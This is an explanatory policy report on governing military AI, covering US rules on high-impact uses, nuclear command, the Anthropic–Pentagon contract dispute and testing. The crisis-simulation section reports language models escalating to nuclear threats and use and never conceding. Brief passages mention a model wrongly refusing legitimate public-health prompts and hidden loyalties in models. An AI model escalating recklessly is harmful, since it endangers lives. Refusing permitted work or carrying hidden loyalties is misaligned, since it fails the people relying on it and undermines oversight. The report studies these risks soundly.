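A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety. Examples include following people in real time by their biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence. They also include software that could spread by itself and damage infrastructure, and work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might turn into weapons.

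Before an agency puts AI to a high-impact use, it must show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives and test the system in realistic conditions. Someone who did not help develop the system must also evaluate it where feasible. The agency should not use the system if its benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

The lists leave agencies considerable discretion. The casualty-estimate rule in effect permits AI use under certain conditions. The word "solely" weakens the rule on reports, because an analyst who edits a chatbot's draft can say that the report no longer rests solely on AI. The false report about the Chinese ship might have escaped the rule in that way. Neither list mentions ranking targets, although the general definition of high impact is broad enough to include it. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous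 weapons. The framework gives no one outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

The framework's current status is uncertain. In April 2026, AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as enacted. In June, President Trump signed a new national security memorandum on AI. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it required the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and adopt frontier models faster. It is unclear from their account whether the 2024 prohibitions survived. An official who wants to rely on the lists should get written confirmation from the agency's lawyers that they still apply. Either way, the lists are useful as a checklist, and an agency can adopt the same limits as its own policy.

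### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments agree more about AI's role in nuclear weapons decisions than about any other use of AI. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2024 framework repeated this commitment in nearly the same words. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

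The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it is not a treaty. It provides for no inspections, and neither government could easily verify what software the other runs in a command bunker. It is also narrower than the American policy, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information a leader would base that decision on.

US law restricts AI in nuclear decisions less than many people might expect. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this statement of policy carries no penalty. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a categorical ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report. The committee left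 out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. For the ban to become law, both chambers must pass the text and the president must sign it.

Even a firm ban of this kind would leave AI a large role. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write in their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the military is integrating AI into the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command. A president could therefore make the decision personally after receiving advice or an alarm from a model.

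### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study how language models behave in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models ran eight simulated countries. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

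The same year, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the results also varied by model. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or simply stated a team's choices. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

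Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely resembling the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical scores Payne used to rank them.

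In 95 per cent of games at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less drastic action, which the program's simulated accidents raised to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

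In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached the tactical nuclear level and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games against them. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

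#### What the games can show about real advice

The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that took the more drastic action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more drastic it was, and enough territory won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games show that restraint loses under these rules, but they don't show that it loses in real crises.

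The 95 per cent figure may also exaggerate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale scores a threat of strategic attack higher than the use of a tactical weapon, and he appears to count every action above the tactical threshold, including such threats. In one game Claude chose such a threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. All three models now have successors. The models also played leaders, whereas a real adviser answers questions from a person who has other advisers, remembers previous crises and would personally suffer in a war.

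So we can't use the games to estimate how often a model would give reckless advice to a real government. They are more useful for refuting a supplier's claim that its model is reliably cautious in a crisis. One game in which the model stops being cautious under a deadline is enough to refute that claim, while twenty games in which it stays cautious would not prove it.

This suggests an easy precaution before allowing a model to advise on a crisis. Staff can give the model the same problem with and without a deadline, describe it from each side's point of view, and repeat the test with another company's model. If the recommendation changes when only the framing has changed, the minister should know that before reading the recommendation.

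### When most alarms are false

A warning system can mislead a leader even if it is very accurate and has no bias towards escalation. Suppose that a system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and that one case in 10,000 is a real attack. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, because harmless cases far outnumber attacks.

Consider a million cases. A hundred of them are attacks, and the system catches 99. The other 999,900 are harmless, but 1 per cent of them set off the alarm anyway, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

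99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1 per cent, even with a working system, because attacks are so rare that a small error rate among the harmless cases produces far more alarms than the attacks do. The frequency of the event being detected is called the base rate. Without it, we can infer little from an accuracy figure about whether an alarm is real.

A second system with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first system's. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so an alarm from both would be right about half the time. With a third independent system, an alarm from all three would be right about 99 per cent of the time. But three systems that read the same satellite feed aren't independent, because one reflection could trigger a false alarm in all of them.

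On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

A detector with the same error rates would be right far more often if launchers were more common among the vehicles it checked. Suppose a unit uses it only on vehicles that a patrol has already found suspicious, and one in five of these is a launcher. Among 500 such vehicles, the detector would correctly flag 99 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flag 4 of the other 400 vehicles, so about 96 per cent of its alarms would be right. If the unit instead pointed the detector at every vehicle in a province, where perhaps one in 10,000 is a launcher, only about 1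 per cent of its alarms would again be right.

An approval should therefore specify where operators will use the system as well as how accurate it is. Very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so a report that one does needs strong independent evidence before anyone plans to board it. Error rates are also hard to measure, especially for events that almost never happen, and a supplier's figure of 99 per cent accuracy may come from conditions unlike those in the field.

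### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys show that people form strong opinions about AI with very little information about how it performs, yet officials sometimes treat trust as a sign that a system is ready. In a September 2026 Politico poll reported by Mother Jones, more than 60 per cent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. In another poll that month, by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 per cent had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

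People who work in national security know more, but they disagree widely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that about 87 per cent had worked for the US government and nearly half had served in the Defense Department. The survey targeted specialists rather than a random sample of officials. The Future of Life Institute, which funded it, campaigns against building superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

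Of the survey's respondents, 87 per cent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The answers vary so widely that many of these experts must be badly wrong, and we can't tell from the survey which ones.

The 111 respondents agreed much more about what they would allow. Some 96 per cent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70 per cent wanted to ban autonomous military action, and 56 per cent wanted to ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation. These answers help in deciding which uses to allow, because they show which ones experienced people would consider unacceptable. But they are judgements about what should happen, and they do not measure how often a detector is wrong.

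The survey also asked whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent answered that it depends entirely on implementation. That is probably the best answer, because each system has to be assessed individually. Such assessments are hard given the shortage of technical experts that officials described to GAO. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the government's inability to verify frontier AI companies' claims a key finding of the survey.

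Trust among a system's own users has a similar weakness. An operator may trust a target detector after working with it for a year, but if nobody told her which of its labels were wrong, she has no way to know whether that trust is justified.

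## Settling in the contract who sets the limits on use

Limits on use are harder for a ministry to drop from a contract than from its own list of permitted uses, because it can't change the contract alone. But contractual limits also give a private company some influence over government decisions. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought over that influence in two federal courts.

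### Four ways to write the limits

Contracts for AI models differ in who can refuse a use, when they can refuse it, and who finds out.

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the developer. The department's own lawyers are the first to decide what "lawful" means. The developer can refuse only before it signs. After that, only people inside the government can refuse, such as a lawyer who advises that an operation is illegal or an officer who won't carry it out. If the work is secret, outsiders may never hear about it.

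The developer can instead write the limits itself, usually in a usage policy that customers must accept. Anthropic did this for Claude, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the policy for military users was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. It could refuse during negotiations, or object later if somebody told it about a breach, but otherwise it relied on the department to monitor its own compliance.

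The parties can also copy limits from existing law or official policy into the contract. The government has to obey the law anyway, but this gives the supplier a contractual claim if the government breaks the rule. If the contract forbids whatever the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons forbids "as amended", for example, the department can loosen the contract by loosening the directive. If the contract instead reproduces the directive's text as it stood on the day of signing, the supplier has to agree to any change to the contract's limits. Under either wording, the department's lawyers have the first chance to refuse a use, and the supplier can object only if it finds out about it.

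Finally, the developer can enforce limits technically, by training the model to decline certain tasks or by filtering requests. The user then learns of a refusal as soon as they make the request, but the developer learns of it only if it receives the logs. The military version of Claude had fewer of these limits than the commercial one. It included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. In 2025 the stricter commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal like that delays a health official's work, but during a rescue it could lead to someone's death.

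### How two exceptions led to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk. Its security agency gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. When the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform in autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but asked to keep two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

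Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026, during the negotiations, Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy. In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put language allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services. From then on, a concession to Anthropic would also have been an exception to his own policy.

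Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from specified government systems or contracts on security grounds. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

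Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred those firms from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

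The formal determination of 3 March relied on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to Civil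 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The department could therefore keep removing Claude while both cases continued.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and exceeded the statute. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the president's order to the civilian agencies.

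On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin applied section 3252 of the defence title of the US Code, which Congress drafted in 2010 to protect military networks from tampering. Under its definition, the danger has to come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, plant a malicious function in it or undermine it in some other way. Lin concluded that the law targets covert attacks, and that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is not carrying out an attack.

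The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition is broader. National Law Review explains that the definition covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that someone can manipulate a product without bad intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges therefore had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

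Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile and deceptive acts listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, that ordinary power might be enough to make the company a supply-chain risk.

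The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The First Amendment protects speech under either law, yet the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin saw retaliation because the announcements were insulting and no one had mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The appeals court saw a contract dispute because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of advocacy for AI safety.

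They also read two earlier incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible operation. Lin pointed out that the agency, the CDC, had been using the commercial version. The evidence before her of the objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to a contractor, and Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic did not object. Lin's account is more detailed and makes the incidents look minor. But the appeals court asked only whether the secretary's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

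The government had a stronger technical argument than either incident. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In May, Rao had similarly called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. If nobody can fully inspect a model, a buyer has to rely partly on its maker. Lin replied that this is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier than the rest.

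#### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, as MeriTalk reported. They had served under both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. They stressed that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination, and wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext."

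Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are suggestive, but they don't show how often the full court let such rulings stand. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

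Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He also claimed in the interview that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be far broader than the two exceptions in Lin's account of the negotiations. Michael may have been describing the commercial terms.

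### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts it published allow use for all lawful purposes and cite existing limits, including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. After public criticism, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans that also mentions commercially acquired personal data. It said it would keep its models in the cloud, operate its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

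On paper, OpenAI combined three of the designs by accepting lawful use as the general rule, copying some law into the contract and keeping some technical limits. How much this restrains the department depends on the filters, which outsiders can't inspect. In a leaked internal memo that Lin's order describes, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the business, but OpenAI's assurances about its own filters aren't independent either.

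Less is known about the other two companies. Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the May agreements for classified networks. The published standard in those agreements is "lawful operational use". They may contain additional limits, but citizens cannot check, and legislators who want to compare the suppliers have little else to go on.

### Who should decide

Officials argue that no private company should set military policy. A general has to know before an operation begins whether a tool will work. If the supplier can decide halfway through that the operation breaches its terms, soldiers might die because of a judgement made by someone far from the fighting. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Eight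 suppliers could also set eight different sets of rules, so a headquarters would have to remember which model it may use to examine which target.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was unworkable, because nobody could wait for a company's permission while a missile was on its way.

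Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, states the principle well for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backs the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says a supplier of mission-critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

That principle supports buying from another supplier, which nobody disputed, but not punishing Anthropic for declining. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. A contract could also address the worry about timing more simply, by forbidding the supplier to interrupt service during an operation and leaving disputes for afterwards. And the department says it does not want the uses Anthropic refused. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or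 in autonomous weapons without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two exceptions would have restricted the department little in practice, although it could reasonably have feared that other suppliers would ask for their own.

Anthropic's best argument is that the law lags behind the technology. An agency can lawfully do many small things, such as reading a public post or looking up one address, that would be alarming if it did them to everyone. Agencies used to lack the staff for that, but a model that reads millions of records removes this practical limit without a vote. A developer also knows where its product fails. If a manufacturer warned that its missile was unreliable in extreme cold, nobody would accuse it of trying to control military strategy.

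Its supporters add that punishment will deter other companies from building safeguards. The 17 former officials wrote that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

But the exception for weapons deserves more deference than the one for surveillance. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is a technical question on which Anthropic has expertise, and tests could eventually change the answer. How much surveillance a country should permit is mainly a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to settle it for everyone, though the company may decline to take part.

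The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. But Lin's injunction had protected it from the broadest measures, and a small company that depended on military contracts could hardly have taken the same risk. Eight companies accepted the lawful-use standard in May, as we would expect if they were frightened. However, Hegseth had said in February that other suppliers never raised these concerns, so some might have signed anyway.

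### Whether a contract can replace a law

Both sides were trying to settle a public question in a supplier's contract. One objection is that procurement is a poor substitute for legislation, and I think that objection is largely correct for surveillance. A contract covers only one supplier, and the department signed with OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic. The people whose data an agency analyses did not sign the contract and usually can't enforce it. The supplier can, but it may not know about a breach, and it has a commercial reason to stay quiet if it does. The terms also expire with the contract. A statute can bind every agency and every model, including those the government builds for itself.

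Legislation has its own weaknesses. Congress moves slowly, and the ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, for example, is still unfinished. Officials can also use a statute in ways few people expected. Two of three judges found that the 2018 law on supply-chain security applied to an American company that had asked for two exceptions, even though the law did not obviously concern such a company.

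Contracts are better suited than legislation to limits that depend on the product. If one version of a model misreads thermal images in the rain, a contract can prohibit using it in those conditions, specify the test it must pass before the ban is lifted, and be amended when the next version arrives. A legislature can't sensibly write a rule that specific. A contract can also require the supplier to hand over test results and logs, so that the buyer doesn't have to rely on promises.

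An official who can't wait for legislation should therefore separate the two kinds of limit. The developer can set limits based on reliability, with the evidence attached and a date for review. Limits that protect citizens' rights should reproduce the text of existing law, in the same words in every supplier's contract. For both kinds, the contract needs to define the forbidden use, name the person who interprets that definition, and include a rule on timing so that a dispute over the terms doesn't shut down a system while people's lives depend on it.

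### Three requests under each design

Suppose a department has a model on its classified network and receives three requests. An analyst wants to search purchased location and browsing data on two million citizens for signs of extremism. An engineer wants the model to choose targets for a drone that will attack without human approval. A planning team wants help with an exercise in which an invented country invades its neighbour. Assume the developer's own limits are the two bans that Anthropic kept.

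| Request | Any-lawful-use clause | Developer's written limits | Law copied into the contract | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching bought data on citizens | Goes ahead if the department's lawyers approve | Breaches the policy, but the developer may never know | Depends on whether the copied text covers bought data | A filter may stop one huge request and miss thousands of small ones |
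| Letting a drone choose targets alone | Goes ahead if it passes the department's own review | Breaches the policy, and a contractor may notice | Depends on the directive's wording at signing | Fails if the drone needs the developer's service to work |
| Planning an exercise | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Probably goes ahead, but a filter may refuse by mistake |

The designs differ most clearly on the request about bought data because American law is uncertain here. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. It did not settle whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap, but the Senate never did. A department with an any-lawful-use clause could therefore approve the search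 based on its own reading of the law. A clause that mentioned bought data would leave its lawyers much less room for interpretation. But someone would still have to notice the search, and if the analyst submitted the records a hundred at a time, each request might look like routine work.

For the drone, what the any-lawful-use clause permits depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban weapons that select their own targets, although senior officials must review some of them before development and use. The department now has to rewrite the directive, so a supplier might want the old text in its contract. A technical limit would stop the drone more reliably, but it should be applied during development, because a drone that loses its targeting software in mid-flight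 may be more dangerous than one that never received it.

The planning exercise is harmless, so the danger is a mistaken refusal. A filter that flags mentions of invasions and strikes might reject the whole scenario, much as the commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Vague written limits can cause trouble too. If the invented invader uses autonomous drones, a cautious contractor might wonder whether the exercise breaches a ban on autonomous warfare. One sentence stating that the ban doesn't apply to simulations would remove that doubt.

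### Depending on one supplier

Even a well-drafted limit is of little use to the supplier or the government if that side can't do without the other. Michael admitted that the department had been dependent on Claude in this way.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within about a week. The military had 180 days, until 1 September. Its chief information officer also told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts. The department chose to remove everything instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and the appeals court accepted its wish for a "clean break". US forces kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks failed. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did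 not use Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether other uses continued.

Replacing a language model takes longer than buying another licence. A rival's model presumably needs the same approvals as a new version of Claude. Staff then have to rewrite instructions they had adjusted to suit Claude, and operators have to learn which mistakes the new model makes.

Contractors face the same work with less information. Their trade associations told Lin's court about cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to re-engineer. It isn't clear how far the ban reaches. According to National Law Review, it might cover a contractor's personnel software if that software uses Claude, and some companies will probably drop Anthropic altogether rather than find out. Steptoe reports that by mid-October the department still had not posted the formal exclusion order it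 needs to apply the ban broadly.

The government also kept wanting things that only Anthropic could offer, and a buyer can switch suppliers easily only when several are about equally good. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. Michael called it "a separate national security moment" in May.

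Buying from several companies solves some of these problems. If one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or refuses a term, the work can continue, and staff can compare the models' answers. The report on AI-enabled coups recommended it as protection against a hidden loyalty in any one model. But a second supplier helps in an emergency only if the department has already approved its model on the same network for the same job. The department should own the prompts and test cases, and do some real work on the spare model every month to check whether it can take over. The contract can oblige a departing supplier to help with the transition.

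Models from several suppliers may still share a weak point. Two models hosted in the same cloud can fail in the same outage, and if the operator uses both through Palantir, the department still depends on Palantir. Models trained on similar text may also make similar mistakes.

Having more suppliers also makes it easier for the department to find one that will accept a dubious request. Suppose eight companies decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so the department has about an 83 per cent chance of finding a willing supplier. Having several suppliers protects a commander if one company is unreasonable, but it does very little to protect citizens from an unreasonable request unless the same limit binds all eight.

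## Testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards

A contract can specify the test a model must pass, but the ministry still has to design that test and find people who can run it. Officials first state the task and the errors they will accept, and testers then try the system on realistic data. People independent of the developer repeat the tests and check where the model and its training data came from. The ministry then approves one fixed version, monitors it in use, and tests again whenever somebody changes it. *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (Petersen, 2025) describes a similar GAO framework for federal agencies, which covers governance, data quality, performance and monitoring over time.

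### Stating the task and the acceptable error

A requirement that a system "accurately identifies vehicles" is too vague for any system to fail. A testable requirement for the launcher detector might be that, in daytime drone video of one province, it finds at least 95 of every 100 launchers and wrongly labels no more than one in 1,000 other vehicles as launchers. The requirement needs both numbers because a system that called every vehicle a launcher would meet the first while mislabeling every other vehicle.

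Officials should write these numbers down before anyone sees a result, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the system scored. They can reasonably start with how well the unit's analysts do on the same video without the software. If the analysts wrongly label one vehicle in 200, a system that wrongly labels one in 1,000 is an improvement, even though some of its mistakes could still kill people. Testers should also measure how analysts do with the software's help, because that is how the unit will work.

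Language models are harder to score. A summary for a minister can contain an invented claim or leave out the one warning that would have changed the decision, and testers have to agree beforehand which of these count as failures. They also need to ask the same question many times and in different words, because the model's answers may vary.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the detector 300 vehicles that aren't launchers, and it labels all of them correctly. If its true rate of false labels were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be:

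0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't say that it is much lower. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

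A rate of 1 per cent allows ten false labels a day if the unit runs the detector on 1,000 such vehicles daily. To support a limit of one in 1,000, which would still allow one false label a day, the testers need about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. A limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no errors, which hardly any ministry could run with real vehicles. Testing alone therefore can't show that a catastrophic error is rare enough, so the ministry also has to limit what the system may do.

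The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are video frames from 30 flights, many of them show the same vehicles in the same light, and a detector that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right. The testers may in effect have closer to 30 trials, which would support a limit no lower than about 10 per cent.

It also assumes that the test conditions match those in the field. Suppose that only 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in heavy rain. Those 60 trials support a limit of about 5 per cent on the rate of false labels in rain. If the detector sees 300 of its 1,000 daily vehicles through rain during the rainy season, up to 15 false labels a day would be consistent with its perfect test record. Testers should therefore count their trials separately for each condition that matters, such as weather, time of day and type of terrain.

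The test result is even less reliable against an enemy, who won't choose cases at random. If enemy soldiers find a kind of decoy that fools the detector, they will use it wherever they can, and a weakness that affected one ordinary case in 100,000 will become common. The ministry needs a separate team to look for such weaknesses. The test can also miss a secret loyalty, because 3,000 questions about vehicles may never mention the person the model favours.

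### Testers who don't answer to the developer

The developer knows its model best and will run the most tests, but it also loses money if the model fails. It may also mislead itself, because public test questions can end up in the training data, and the model will then score well on them without being able to do the task. A ministry should keep its own test cases secret from the developer and the integrator. It should also replace them regularly, because a supplier that adjusts its product after every failed test gradually fits it to those cases.

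The ministry's own programme office is not fully independent either, because it has usually promised a delivery date. The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly for this reason. This office approves test plans for major weapons, oversees the armed services' tests under realistic conditions, and reports its findings to both Congress and the defence secretary.

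In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cuts came as the department was adopting AI faster, and it isn't clear how much capacity the office has regained since. An official who hears that the office is overseeing a system should ask who there has read the test plan and whether anyone from the office will attend the tests.

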